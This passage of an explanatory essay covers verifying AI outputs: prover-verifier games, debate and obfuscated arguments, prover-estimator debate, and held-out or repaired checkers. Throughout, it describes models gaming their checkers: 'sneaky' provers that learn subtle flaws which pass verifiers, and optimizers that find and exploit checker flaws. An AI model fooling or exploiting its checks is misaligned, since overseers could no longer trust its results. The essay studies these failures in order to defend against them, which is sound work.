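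For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less reliably. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the untrained model, with solutions that were just as easy to judge. It was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

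The verifier was fixed within each round. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, though this took more training as the rounds went on. The flaws in its solutions also changed, from several obvious mistakes per solution to a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People found the later flaws harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

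The verifier's size mattered too. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers, a verifier trained with a hundredth as much computation as the prover resisted every attack after the first round, for as long as the attacks ran. A verifier trained with a thousandth as much computation as the prover remained exploitable until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes.

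*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without a legibility tax.

A verifier trained on examples may still fail against a prover unlike those it was trained on. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) addresses this with a method for learning to check individual reasoning steps. Its formal guarantees cover fixed generators, generators in training and adversaries. Another approach is to write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method by Amit and colleagues in which a trained model has to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model's success in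 convincing it is averaged over a distribution of inputs.

A small example shows why that division is useful. Suppose a model claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, and supplies the numbers 3 and −2 as proof. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that

$$3\times 30-2\times 42=6.$$

Every common divisor of 30 and 42 must then divide 6, so none can be larger. No amount of training lets a model get a wrong answer past this check. Typical-case statistics are needed only to predict how often the model will fail to prove a correct answer. If that prediction is wrong, the verifier may reject more correct answers than expected, but it still won't accept wrong ones. Such a verifier is possible only for properties that someone can state exactly.

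### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for checking properties that only people can judge. One AI system defends an answer by breaking its argument into smaller claims, and an opponent chooses one to challenge. The first system then breaks down that claim, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. Debate is close to Christiano's answer about hidden flaws, and it relies on the opponent being able to find the flaw.

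*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the opponent knows the debater is wrong but can't feasibly find the false claim. The debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes, then divides the possible divisors into, say, ten ranges and claims that each contains no divisor. A quick test tells both sides that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false, but finding which one would require factoring the number. The opponent has to guess a range, the debater divides that range again, and a single wrong guess leaves the opponent attacking a true claim. For a 2,048-bit product of two primes of equal length, the opponent would have to guess right about 300 times in a row.

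This is an obfuscated argument, meaning both sides know it has a flaw but neither can find it. Such arguments also arose spontaneously in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. An approver could run the quick test for primes directly, but most questions worth debating have no such shortcut.

In prover–estimator debate, the opponent, now called the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Later rounds settle the bets, and human judgment settles the last one. If there are ten ranges and the estimator doesn't know which contains the divisor, it can give each claim a 10% chance of being false and still conclude that the whole argument fails. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it has no profitable bet.

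An honest prover needs two conditions to win. It must be able to answer every question in its own breakdown correctly, and the argument must be stable. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, stability requires

$$P(\text{conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, so $\rho=4$. If an argument has ten parts and all of them must be true, $\rho=10$, because one false part in an unknown place gives each part only a 10% chance of being wrong but always defeats the conclusion.

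The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for $\rho=4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho=10$. The estimator needs computation that grows with the inverse square of the guaranteed payoff to hold a dishonest prover below it, so it needs about 1,500 times as much for $\rho=10$ as for $\rho=4$. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts per level. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant and call the two sides' efforts comparable, but that is realistic only for very small $q$.

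The estimator can win against a false argument even if the argument is unstable. But the protocol also rejects true arguments when the prover can't find a stable breakdown, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Three new co-authors found an error in this theorem in the first version of the paper and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

The guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, and it assumes that the final human judgments are correct. It also lets the estimator adapt to the prover's strategy, so the estimator moves second and has the advantage that the attacker had in the theorems about SAT solvers. The result therefore gives no assurance about an estimator that stays fixed after training.

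### Changing the checker

Approvers can also vary an ordinary checker, for example by keeping a second checker out of training and using it only to evaluate the finished model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that training then doesn't directly reward the model for fooling this second checker. But developers still apply some optimization pressure against it if they use its results to stop training runs or change their settings, much as researchers overfit to a test set.

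Suppose every training run produces a flawed model, the held-out checker misses the flaw 2% of the time, and the developer keeps adjusting the settings until a model passes. After 50 runs, the chance that a flawed model has passed is

$$1-0.98^{50}=64\%.$$

Using a new held-out checker for each run wouldn't help if each one also misses 2%, because the developer still stops at the first run that passes. Anyone relying on the result therefore needs to know how many runs failed before one passed.

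A held-out checker also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. In the train puzzles, renaming the trains exposed answers that the usual checker had accepted, and a second checker with the same incomplete specification would have accepted them too. Lean's official kernel and nanoda were written independently, but both accepted one of the false proofs.

Retraining or replacing the checker during training makes old exploits less useful, but the optimizer can search for new ones. With the reward that worked best in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, sneaky provers needed more time with each round. With another reward, which put correctness (incorrectness for the sneaky prover) ahead of persuasion, the time they needed fell between rounds 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that the verifier learned to recognize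 the style instead of the errors.

Repairing a checker after each failure requires someone to notice the failure, but a false acceptance looks like any other pass. The FAR.AI essay warns that a model may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it. Even a finished repair takes time to reach everyone. Jia and colleagues describe an eBPF verifier bug that developers had already fixed, but not in every version of Linux, so programmers still had to work around it. That bug caused wrongful rejections, but the same delay in fixing a bug that caused false acceptances would give submitters time to exploit it.

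Repairing a checker protects it less when the next optimizer searches harder. Suppose a checker has three flaws, which are exploited by one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million of a model's drafts. A training run with 160,000 drafts will almost certainly reveal the first two, and the developer can fix both. Another run of the same size then has only a 15% chance of revealing the third, so the checker may look sound. A run a hundred times larger would produce about 16 drafts that exploit it.
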